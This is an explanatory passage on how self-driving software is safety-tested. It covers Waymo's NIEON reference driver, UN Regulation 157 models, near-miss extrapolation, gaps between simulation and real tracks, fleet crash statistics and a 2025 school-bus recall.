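Waymo compares its software with a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a driver who is sober and always looking at the developing danger. Kusano and colleagues point out that no such driver exists, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes.

NIEON's response time is not fixed. Waymo's researchers fitted a straight line to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

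response time = c + k × ramp-up time.

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to develop, so NIEON responds faster to an abrupt cut-in than to a gradual one. The fixed-delay model doesn't make this adjustment. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the two models brake similarly. NIEON can also swerve, so the tester simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, although a human would have to choose without knowing the outcome.

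| Reference driver | When it responds to a cut-in | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157, formula | 0.35 s after the reference point | Brakes at 6 m/s² |
| Regulation 157, fixed-delay model | 1.15 s after the other car leaves its usual position, if the TTC is below 2 s | Brakes at up to 7.6 m/s² |
| Regulation 157, Fuzzy Safety Model | 0.75 s after it predicts a conflict | Brakes at up to 6 m/s², depending on the danger |
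| NIEON | Sooner if the event is more abrupt | Brakes or swerves, whichever works best |

Regulation 157 uses its models to decide whether a particular scenario is preventable, whereas Waymo adds up results over groups of similar scenarios, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. In each group, Waymo's software must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON. The software can therefore crash in a scenario where NIEON avoids a collision and still pass, if it does better than NIEON in others in the same group. Kusano and colleagues argue that outperforming the model in every variation isn't feasible, partly because NIEON's result is always the best of three manoeuvres.

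Waymo cites reconstructions of fatal crashes as evidence that NIEON is a demanding standard. In crashes where another road user started the conflict, NIEON would have prevented 84% of the serious injury risk if it had replaced the responding driver. However, Waymo sets the strictness of its own test by changing c, the constant in the response time. It uses a smaller c, which makes the model respond faster, for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

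The new UN rules also require an ADS to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, but draft guidance lets manufacturers explain how they apply this standard. According to a summary of GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the guidance does not presume that any one approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore judge the same collision against different reference drivers.

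### Do near misses predict crashes?

Near-miss measures help estimate safety only if they are related to crashes. The simplest way to connect the two is a ratio, such as one crash per 10,000 near misses. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) argues that such ratios are hard to keep stable and barely reflect how crashes physically happen.

*Extreme value theory* instead estimates how quickly near misses become rarer as they become more severe, and extends that trend to a TTC of zero, which is a crash. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes two versions. One divides the observations into blocks, such as hours, and uses the most dangerous value in each. The other uses all values beyond a threshold. For the threshold version, the probability that a near miss turns into a crash is

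P = (1 + ξL/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where L is the TTC below which an event counts as a near miss, σ describes how widely the TTC values spread below L, and ξ describes the shape of the distribution's tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−L/σ). Multiplying P by the number of near misses expected over a year gives the expected crashes per year.

The result depends heavily on ξ. With L = 1.5 seconds and σ = 0.3 seconds, the formula gives:

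| ξ | Crashes per 100,000 near misses |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,734 |
| 0 | 674 |
| −0.1 | 98 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

With 100 observed near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so adjacent rows are hard to tell apart. With 10,000 near misses, the standard error falls to about 0.01, but the estimate still depends on the trend continuing beyond the most severe event observed.

Researchers have applied the method to simulated and real traffic. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning* (2026) fits the threshold version to simulated near misses and cites earlier studies in which extreme value methods predicted crash numbers more accurately than regression. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues used TTC values from automated vehicles' sensors to estimate crash risk on main roads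 in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

The link between near misses and crashes is likely to be weaker for crashes that an ADS causes. Extrapolation works best if crashes are more severe versions of the observed near misses. A human driver who brakes slightly too late may have a near miss, and one who brakes even later crashes. An ADS that usually brakes early but occasionally fails to detect a car may produce almost no near misses before it crashes at full speed. Its good record in the other cases contains no information about how often detection fails.

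The near misses must also occur as often in the data as in real traffic, which rules out the unweighted results of a search for dangerous cut-ins.

### Failures without a near miss

An ADS can also drive badly without coming close to a collision. If it runs a red light at an empty junction, the TTC is never small. Detecting this requires a separate oracle that checks the state of the traffic light. Regulation 157 makes compliance with traffic rules a separate requirement.

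The same applies to emergency vehicles. Drivers on a congested motorway move aside to form a corridor where national rules or common practice require it. The United Nations text permits the system to cross lane markings for this purpose and requires it to respond to emergency vehicles. An ego vehicle that stays in its lane with an ambulance stuck behind it would pass every test in the table of 56 cut-ins. An oracle for this failure could measure how long the ambulance waits.

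Obstruction of other traffic is harder to define, because every vehicle slows others down sometimes. For lane changes, Regulation 157 sets a limit on how much the ego vehicle may inconvenience the car behind. If that car was fully visible for at least a second before the manoeuvre, it must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins. The gap must also never fall below the distance the ego vehicle covers in one second. With the ego vehicle at 30 m/s and the other car at 40, the initial gap must therefore be at least

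10 × 0.4 + 10²/(2 × 3) + 30 × 1 = 51 metres.

An ego vehicle that changes lanes with a gap of 35 metres might cause no collision, but it would break this rule.

A test oracle can pass a vehicle that stops for no reason, even if the stop causes a crash. Waymo's collision count excludes impacts to only the rear of its vehicle and impacts while the vehicle is stationary. Kusano and colleagues explain that the ADS and NIEON would have the same result in these cases. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of responses to other people's mistakes, but another test has to check for unnecessary stops. Waymo's count of serious injury events can still include rear impacts.

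An evasive manoeuvre can also cause a second conflict, for example if the ego vehicle swerves into the next lane and a car there hits it. Waymo's method does not estimate this risk, because the result would depend on how the other drivers react.

Finally, the ego vehicle can do further harm after an impact. Regulation 157 requires the system to respond to a collision according to traffic rules, for instance by stopping. If the simulation ends at the first contact, the oracle cannot distinguish a vehicle that stops and stays there from one that drives on with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

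## Do simulated results hold on real roads?

The same scenario can end differently in a simulator and on a road, so a simulated result can be wrong in two ways. It can miss a failure that would occur in reality (*false confidence*) or show one that would not (a *false alarm*). False alarms waste time because engineers look for a fault in the vehicle when the fault is in the simulator. False confidence is more dangerous because a developer may release a vehicle that fails on the road.

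Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios both in a simulator and on a test track, with these invented results:

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 20 (false alarms) |
| Passes in simulation | 30 (false confidence) | 940 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 950 scenarios, or 95%, mainly because most of the scenarios are easy. But the simulator detects only 10 of the 40 real failures. A simulator that marked every run as a pass would agree with the real verdicts in 96% of scenarios and detect none of the failures.

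To save time, testers often repeat on the track only the tests that failed in simulation. In this example, they would find the 20 false alarms but none of the 30 missed failures. To find the missed failures, they would also have to repeat tests that passed in simulation, and only about one in 32 of those fails on the track.

### What researchers have measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues, whose survey of the reality gap appeared in October 2026, selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications. About 76% of the studies try to reduce the gap, for example with more realistic images or better models of traffic. The other 24% only measure it. The studies compare these quantities, and one study can appear in several rows:

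| Quantity | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor signals or detected objects | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed and path | 96 |
| Vehicle motion, such as acceleration and steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions and TTC | 34 |
| No metric reported | 23 |

Only 61 studies report metrics from more than one of the first four rows, and only three cover all four. Eighty-nine studies did not test a driving function, so they could not show whether a more realistic simulation changes what an ADS does. Of the studies that aim only to reduce the gap, 15 do not substantively evaluate whether they succeeded.

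These numbers cover only English-language, peer-reviewed research since 2018, and companies may have better unpublished evidence. The numbers also don't show how many studies compared simulated results with real ones, because a study can count collisions without running the same scenario on a road.

### Why realistic images are not enough

A difference between simulation and reality matters for a verdict only if it changes the system's behaviour enough to turn a pass into a failure or the reverse. Comparing simulated images with real ones does not show whether the behaviour changes or by how much.

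In the cut-in used earlier, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s. The system brakes at 4 m/s² after 0.5 seconds and needs a gap of 17.5 metres to avoid a collision. If the simulator produces perfect images but delivers them 0.1 seconds sooner than the real camera, the simulated system reacts after 0.4 seconds and needs only 16.5 metres. With a gap of 17 metres, the system passes in simulation, but the real vehicle hits the other car at a relative speed of 2 m/s. If the tester tries every whole number of metres from 5 to 60, this is the only one of the 56 tests where the simulated and real results differ.

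The images can also look wrong without affecting the result. Crude buildings beside the road may not affect software that detects cars by lidar. To learn which differences matter, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend changing one property of the simulation at a time and recording whether the verdict changes.

### A small car and its digital twin

Physical experiments are expensive and can damage the vehicle, so researchers often use small electric cars. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16 scale car with its *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the car and its track. The real track was 11 metres long, and the car drove at up to 5 km/h. Its only task was to stay on the track, using a camera and a neural network that chose the steering angle.

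The researchers altered the camera images while the car was driving, using 19 effects such as blur, noise and artificial fog. They tested three networks with each effect at five strengths, which gave 285 pairs of runs. Each pair had one real run and one simulated run. They scored each run from 0 to 15, depending on how badly and how early the car left the track. The two scores were equal in 165 pairs (58%). The real car did worse in 76 pairs and the simulated car in 44.

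How closely the simulated and real results matched depended on how the images were altered. With altered brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the simulated car completed the lap without leaving the track in 18 of 45 runs, but the real car did so in 7. With reduced image resolution, the real car did slightly better, completing 35 runs to the simulated car's 30. Simulation also overstated the harm from adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to mislead the network. In 36 pairs of runs with such attacks, the simulated car did worse than the real car in 16 and better in none. The researchers suggest that noise in real images makes the attacks less effective.

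Of 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the real track. The researchers could predict many of these failures from the network's uncertainty about its steering in simulation. By selecting only the passes with above-median uncertainty for real tests, they avoided 44 of the 86 runs and still found 21 of the 25 failures. The four they missed are 16% of the failures, though the researchers describe them as just 5% of the tests.

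Some of the disagreement in the study may come from differences between the networks, because the researchers trained one version of each network on simulated images for the simulated car and another on real images for the real car. In a normal safety test, the same software would drive in both settings.

### Separating sensor errors from motion errors

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the same type of small car but replaced simulated parts with real ones step by step. They tested in four modes:

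- *Simulation*: the car, its sensors and its surroundings are all simulated.
- *Vehicle-in-the-loop*: a real car drives, but the software receives simulated sensor signals.
- *Mixed reality*: a real car drives with real sensors, and the computer inserts simulated obstacles into their signals.
- *Real*: the car, sensors and obstacles are all real.

The car had to stay in its lane and avoid two stationary obstacles. One driving system was a single neural network that turned camera images into steering and speed commands. The other used separate modules to detect obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor, plan a path and follow it.

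On an easy layout, neither system failed in any mode, so all the verdicts agreed. These are the failures on a harder layout, with an obstacle on a bend, and in a second room that the camera network had not seen in training:

| System and location | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder layout | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, harder layout | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
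| Camera network, new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The same simulator gave false alarms for the camera network on the harder layout but overstated the network's performance in the new room. On the harder layout, the network failed with a real car and simulated images but not with the same car and mostly real images, so the simulated images caused the false alarms. The network had been trained on real images of the room with the harder layout, and the simulated ones looked quite different.

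The modular system's failures also came from sensing. When the researchers gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. The simulated depth sensor was too good to reveal the problem. But with only eight runs per mode, a difference as large as 0 versus 4 failures would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the true failure rates were equal.

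The simulated car's motion was inaccurate too. Its turning radius was 45% too small in left turns, compared with 14% in right turns, possibly because the developers had calibrated the simulator on right turns. But when the modular system was given exact obstacle positions, its real and simulated paths differed by only 0.25 metres. Its controller steered towards fixed points on the planned path, so it could probably correct much of the error. A large error in one component of a simulator may therefore have little effect on the test result.

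Mixed-reality tests gave the same verdicts as the real tests in every row of the table. They still need a real car and a track, so they cannot replace thousands of simulated runs, but they let testers check selected results without risking a collision with a real obstacle.

### What small cars can and cannot show

Experiments with small cars show that simulated and physical tests can give different verdicts even when researchers have carefully copied the track and camera. These experiments include real sensor noise, delays and motors, and researchers can let the cars fail hundreds of times. They can also swap one component at a time to find out what caused a difference in verdicts.

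The rates of disagreement do not apply to full-size cars. A 1:16 scale car travelling at 1.4 m/s covers as many of its own lengths per second as a full-size car at 22 m/s. If both brake at 6 m/s², the small car stops within 16 centimetres, equivalent to 2.6 metres at full size, while the full-size car needs 42 metres. The small car also lacks the weight and suspension of a full-size one, and these experiments contained no moving traffic. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, but of different magnitude. Their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap between simulation and reality.

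### A full-size car on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated tests with track tests of a full-size automated car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The researchers scanned the site with lidar and cameras and built a detailed copy of it in the LGSVL simulator. In their scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, paused and continued. On the track, a dummy played the pedestrian. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the pause lasted.

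Some of the safe and unsafe cases found in simulation were repeated on a track. Of the simulated failures, 62.5% (5 of 8 runs) were also unsafe on the track, and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. Of the simulated passes, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

These percentages are encouraging but uncertain. Even if the eight runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first percentage would extend from about 24% to 91%. The researchers also chose the cases from the simulated results, so the percentages do not describe randomly selected encounters. The tests covered only one kind of manoeuvre at low speed.

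Simulation and track tests can also give the same pass or fail result when the distances differ widely. In one near miss, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. If the required minimum distance were 1.5 metres, the car would pass both tests, but if it were 3 metres, the car would pass in simulation and fail on the track.

### When two simulators disagree

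Most developers of research software have no digital twin and use a general-purpose simulator. The choice of simulator can change the test result. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives an example of a lane-keeping system that passed on a road in the Udacity simulator but failed on the same road in Donkey and BeamNG. Borg and colleagues found low agreement between two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, when they tested a pedestrian-detection system.

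Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tried to make use of such disagreements. They ran lane-keeping networks on the same roads in Udacity and BeamNG, which they call *digital siblings*, and grouped the roads by the number of bends and the sharpness of the tightest one. For each group, they multiplied the two failure rates:

combined failure score = P₁ × P₂.

If the network fails on every road of a group in one simulator and on none in the other, the score is zero. If it fails on 50% of the roads in one and 80% in the other, the score is 0.4.

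The researchers then checked how well this score predicted failures in the digital twin of the 1:16 car, not the physical car. They made six comparisons, one for each combination of three networks and two kinds of image. In four of them, the combined score correlated better with the twin's failure rates than either simulator alone, though in two of those four the improvement was 0.01 or less. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

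Multiplication reduces false alarms because a failure has to occur in both simulators to count. On one group of roads with three bends, for example, a network failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG or the digital twin, so the score of zero was correct. But multiplication also increases false confidence, because a real failure that appears in only one simulator also scores zero. A tester who is mainly worried about missing real failures could instead investigate every scenario that fails in at least one simulator, but this would produce more false alarms.

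Two simulators can also share an error. If both overestimate how well tyres grip a wet road, they can give the same wrong result. Using simulators built on different technology may reduce this risk, but similar technology doesn't guarantee similar results. Udacity and the digital twin run on the same game engine and physics software, yet BeamNG's failure rates correlated better with the twin's than Udacity's did in five of the six comparisons.

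### Different results from the same simulator

Even the same simulator may give different results when a tester repeats a run. Software engineers call a test *flaky* if its verdict changes although nobody has changed the software or the test.

Many driving simulators use game engines, which divide work among several processors and may finish the steps in a different order each time. Image generation and physics calculations can also introduce variation, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026). A camera image that arrives one step later can delay braking slightly, which changes every image after it. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that pedestrians in CARLA move randomly even if the tester fixes the random seed.

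Estimates of how common this is vary widely:

- *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation in CARLA when researchers repeated tests with the same starting conditions.
- In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), between 1% and 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure.
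- Amini and colleagues examined two widely used open-source simulators in five set-ups and found that flaky tests were common, according to Biagiola and colleagues. The variation could significantly affect the results of search algorithms that use random choices.
- Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

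Flaky tests weaken one of the main advantages of simulation, the ability to compare two software versions under identical conditions. Suppose a system fails in 20% of runs of the same scenario. If the tester runs it once before and once after an update that changes nothing relevant, the two results will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Even with ten runs, the tester has an 11% chance of seeing no failure.

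Some researchers discard flaky tests, whose verdict changes between runs of the same scenario. The verdict is most likely to change when the system barely passes or barely fails, so discarding these tests can remove the most informative scenarios. Running each scenario several times and reporting the failure rate keeps them. Real runs vary too. For example, the small modular car failed in four of eight attempts at the same task. A fair comparison between simulation and reality therefore uses failure rates rather than single runs. Repeating runs reduces the effect of chance, but it does not correct errors in the simulation model.

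### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

Developers can avoid many simulator problems by testing software on real recordings. In such an open-loop test, a steering network receives each recorded image, and the score is the average difference between its steering and the human driver's. But a good score is weak evidence that the network can drive.

Suppose two networks each steer in a direction that is wrong by 0.5 degrees on average. The first network's errors alternate between left and right and cancel out, while the second's are always to the left. At 30 m/s, a constant error of this size moves the car sideways by 0.26 metres per second, so a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would cross the line after about 3.3 seconds. Both networks have the same open-loop score. The second might correct itself once the camera shows that the car is off-centre, but a recording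 of a car in the middle of its lane has no such images with which to test this.

According to Stocco and colleagues, Codevilla and colleagues found that open-loop errors did not correlate with driving quality and that networks with similar errors could drive very differently. Ul Haq and colleagues found that open-loop tests were too optimistic because small, acceptable errors could add up to a safety violation in closed-loop tests.

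The small-car experiments support this. In undisturbed driving, Stocco and colleagues found that the real and simulated cars had similar steering angles, with no significant difference, but took significantly different paths. In the digital-siblings study, the two simulators' combined steering errors were statistically indistinguishable from the digital twin's in all six comparisons, but the failure rates matched only moderately. A tester who relied on the steering statistics would have trusted the simulators too much.

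### Checking a simulator part by part

*Validation* means comparing a simulator with real-world measurements. Engineers usually check each component separately before checking the whole system, because this makes a mismatch easier to explain.

| Part | Comparison with reality | What can remain undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Record a real scene, simulate the same scene and compare the objects detected at each distance | Delays, and errors once the vehicle leaves the recorded path |
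| Vehicle motion | Give the real and simulated vehicles the same commands and compare stopping distances and turning circles | Behaviour on other surfaces or with other loads |
| Traffic | Compare simulated gaps, speeds and reactions with recorded ones | Rare behaviour, and reactions to an unusual ego vehicle |
| Whole system | Run the same software in matching scenarios on a track and in simulation, and compare verdicts | Situations outside the tested scenarios |

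Learned simulators need the same checks, and their developers should use recordings that did not serve as training data.

A simulation built from accurate components can still be inaccurate as a whole. Suppose a real camera system and its simulation both miss the car ahead in 10% of images, at 20 images per second. In the simulation, each miss is independent, so the chance of missing the car in ten particular images in a row is one in 10 billion. In reality, the misses come in bursts, for example when the sun shines into the lens, and the software fails to detect the car for half a second at a time. The real vehicle may therefore brake too late where the simulated one would brake in time, even though their average detection rates are identical.

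A tester checking the whole system must decide whether to limit the share of simulated passes that would fail on the track or the share of real failures that simulation misses. If the tester selects 60 simulated passes at random and all of them pass on the track, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of simulated passes would fail. The simulator in the first table meets this limit, at about 3%, but still misses three quarters of the real failures. To show with the same confidence that a simulator misses fewer than 5% of real failures, the tester would need about 60 independent real failures, all of which also appear in simulation. If 4% of scenarios fail, collecting them takes about 1,500 track runs. The tester can't reduce this number by running only scenarios that fail in simulation, because that would exclude the failures that simulation misses.

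### Valid for one claim but not another

A simulator can be accurate enough for one conclusion and not for another. Suppose its brakes are 10% too strong, so that the ego vehicle in the cut-in brakes at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4. Version A of the software reacts after 0.5 seconds and version B after 0.4. These are the gaps they need to avoid a collision:

| Version | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|
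| A | 16.4 m | 17.5 m |
| B | 15.4 m | 16.5 m |

The simulator correctly shows that B needs a smaller gap than A, but wrongly predicts that A would avoid a collision with a gap of 17 metres. The ranking could also be wrong if A relied on braking and B on swerving, because the error would then favour A.

Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore argue that developers should validate a simulator for a particular decision, system and range of scenarios. When engineers use a simulator to find faults, false alarms may be acceptable if they can check the failures on a track. A pass-or-fail decision needs accurate results near the threshold between pass and fail. An estimate of the crash rate also needs realistic figures for how often each situation occurs. Regulators ask manufacturers to document such checks in a *credibility assessment*.

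Which simplifications are acceptable also depends on the claim being tested. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, allows idealised perception in its virtual-testing procedure. Such a test can show how the vehicle reacts to a car it has detected, but not whether its sensors would detect that car.

An imperfect simulator can still make a failure-rate estimate more precise if the tester has some matching track runs. *Sim2Val*, one of the methods in the survey, uses a statistical technique called *control variates*. In its basic form, the estimate is

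real failure rate ≈ R + β × (S − s),

where R is the share of track runs that failed, s is the share of failures when the simulator runs the same scenarios, and S is the simulated failure rate over a much larger sample. If s is above S, the track scenarios were probably harder than average, and the formula lowers the estimate. The constant β determines the size of the correction. Both samples must come at random from the same distribution of scenarios.

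If the tester uses the best value of β and a very large simulated sample, the number of track runs needed for a given precision falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between simulated and real results. With a correlation of 0.9, the tester needs 81% fewer track runs. In the first table, 95% of verdicts agree but the correlation is only 0.26, so the tester needs about 7% fewer.

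## Has simulation predicted how deployed vehicles behave?

Developers can check a single simulated result with a track test, but to check a broader claim, such as how often the vehicles will crash, they need to publish a prediction before release and later compare it with the deployed fleet's crash rate. Waymo has published simulation results and crash figures for its fleet, but the simulation studies discussed here date from 2020 to 2022, and none includes a forecast of the crash rate of the driverless service that followed.

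### Replaying ten years of fatal crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, examined whether Waymo's software would have avoided fatal crashes involving human drivers. They chose Chandler, Arizona, because Waymo ran driverless taxis there, and began with all 107 fatal crashes in the city from 2008 to 2017. They obtained usable records for 92 and dropped one because the road had changed. The first collisions in the other 91 crashes involved 166 road users. Of these, the researchers kept only cars and other light vehicles without trailers, on Waymo-mapped roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. This left 91 vehicles in 72 crashes.

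An engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who would use the results or why. The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with a simulated Waymo vehicle. Waymo's software keeps to the speed limit, so if it took over from a speeding driver, it would reach the junction late and might miss the conflict. To prevent this, the researchers timed its approach so that the two road users would collide if neither reacted. The other road user never braked or swerved, which made the test harder. The researchers ran each simulation five times and counted the worst result.

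The study distinguishes the *initiator*, whose unexpected action started the conflict, from the *responder*, who had to react to it:

| Role of the Waymo vehicle | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind. In the four that became less severe, another vehicle turned left across its path. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in the best of these four, but only from 48% to 37% in the worst. In 20 of the 32 collisions that the software avoided as responder, it didn't need to brake hard or swerve.

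The perfect result for initiators is limited evidence of safety. The human initiators had typically run a red light, drifted out of their lane or turned without enough of a gap, and software that obeys traffic lights and stays in its lane avoids such crashes almost by definition. By the 3/n rule, 52 successes rule out only failure rates above about 6%. More importantly, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, a collection of human crashes contains none of the mistakes that only an ADS would make.

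The responder result is more informative, but with only 39 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of crashes avoided is about 67% to 91%. It also compares the system only with drivers who had failed to prevent a death. NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver, would also have removed most of the serious injury risk in such crashes, so much of the benefit may come simply from paying attention.

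The simulation may also have been too easy because it assumed typical sensor performance, without occasional drops, and mostly left out other traffic that could have blocked the view. Some collisions were avoided only narrowly, so a slightly different reconstruction could have changed the outcome.

### Thirteen thousand tests before a launch

The collision-avoidance tests that Kusano and colleagues describe helped Waymo decide whether to start driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The software went through more than 13,000 simulated scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. The researchers sorted the scenarios into 35 groups, and the software did at least as well as NIEON in every group. They published this overall pass but not the collision counts behind it.

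These tests could not have produced a crash rate, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur in traffic. The selection also favours scenarios of intermediate difficulty, which show the clearest differences between faster and slower reactions. Kusano and colleagues say they don't attempt to predict the number of collisions.

A simulated collision count may relate only loosely to safety on the road, as one of their examples shows. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new software version had more collisions than the previous one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. The reviewers judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, since the software still met the criteria. They may well have been right, but they did not treat the higher count as a forecast of more collisions on the road.

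Waymo also checked its scenario database against road testing. When a test driver took over, a simulation could estimate what would have happened otherwise. The researchers reviewed 419 simulated collisions of this kind in which another road user had started the conflict. The database did not cover 106 of them (25%), including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in new ways. The researchers added the missing scenarios. Most conflicts were already covered, but the 25% shows how much a carefully built database can omit before road testing begins.

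To check its simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track before each launch. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and in most runs the simulated vehicle must be level with or ahead of the real one. The collision condition compares only totals, so it would still be met if two scenarios ended in collisions only in simulation and two others only on the track. The track tests also use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, so they don't check the simulator on the 52% of scenarios that involve a conflict with a vehicle.

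*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) presents collision-avoidance testing as only one part of the evidence for a launch. Another is what Waymo calls simulated deployment, in which new software drives through large amounts of recorded traffic. This comes closer to estimating a crash rate than collision-avoidance testing does, because ordinary drives contain each kind of situation about as often as it occurs on the road. But neither Scanlon and colleagues nor Kusano and colleagues report a crash rate from simulated deployment.

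### Predicted and actual contacts

Waymo came closest to publishing predictions alongside outcomes in 2020. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues) lists every collision and minor contact that Waymo's vehicles had on public roads during the study period, as well as every contact that, according to simulation, would have occurred if a test driver had not taken over.

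The two lists contain different events, so one can't validate the other. Once the driver has taken over, nobody can observe what the software would have done. A simulator that wrongly predicted half of these contacts would produce a list that looked just as plausible.

The results agree with the later crash reconstructions on one point, the kinds of crash the software avoids. Schwall and colleagues found no cases of the vehicle leaving the road or hitting a fixed object, and the simulated vehicle in the Chandler study avoided all six single-vehicle crashes. This agreement doesn't cover how often the software has other kinds of crash.

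### What the fleet has done since

Waymo's latest analysis covers about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company says its vehicles were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The differences were larger for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026).

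These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers (841 divided by 0.82) and 185 for Waymo, or 3.8 and 0.68 per million miles. With 185 crashes, chance alone would move the reduction only between about 79% and 85%. The human benchmark is a larger source of uncertainty because the 1,026 crashes are an estimate. A fair benchmark has to describe similar roads, count the same kinds of crash and allow for unreported crashes, which Kusano and colleagues mention as a known gap in crash databases. A larger allowance makes Waymo's reduction look larger, so an error in either direction would bias the comparison. If the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would still be 64%. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear.

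A study from outside the company also found that Waymo vehicles crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied roughly 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These figures cover crashes in general, so they aren't a direct test of the 82% figure for injury crashes. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, and an average over several cities can hide such differences. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human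 drivers.

The 82% matches, by coincidence, the share of responder collisions that the software avoided in the Chandler simulations. The simulated figure is a share of fatal crashes that other people started, while the fleet figure compares rates of injury crashes of every kind. Including the initiators would raise the simulated figure to 92%.

The fleet's record is still too short to show whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. If Waymo's rate were 82% lower, there would be a 41% chance of at least one death over that distance. Even with no deaths, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate. Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars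 Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). That makes a low death rate more likely, but the rare failures that could kill someone may differ from those that cause most serious crashes.

### The school buses

A fleet can have few crashes and still drive badly in ways that testing should have caught. In 2025, Waymo vehicles stopped for school buses but sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

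The software has a feature that keeps the vehicle from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified its own vehicle as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

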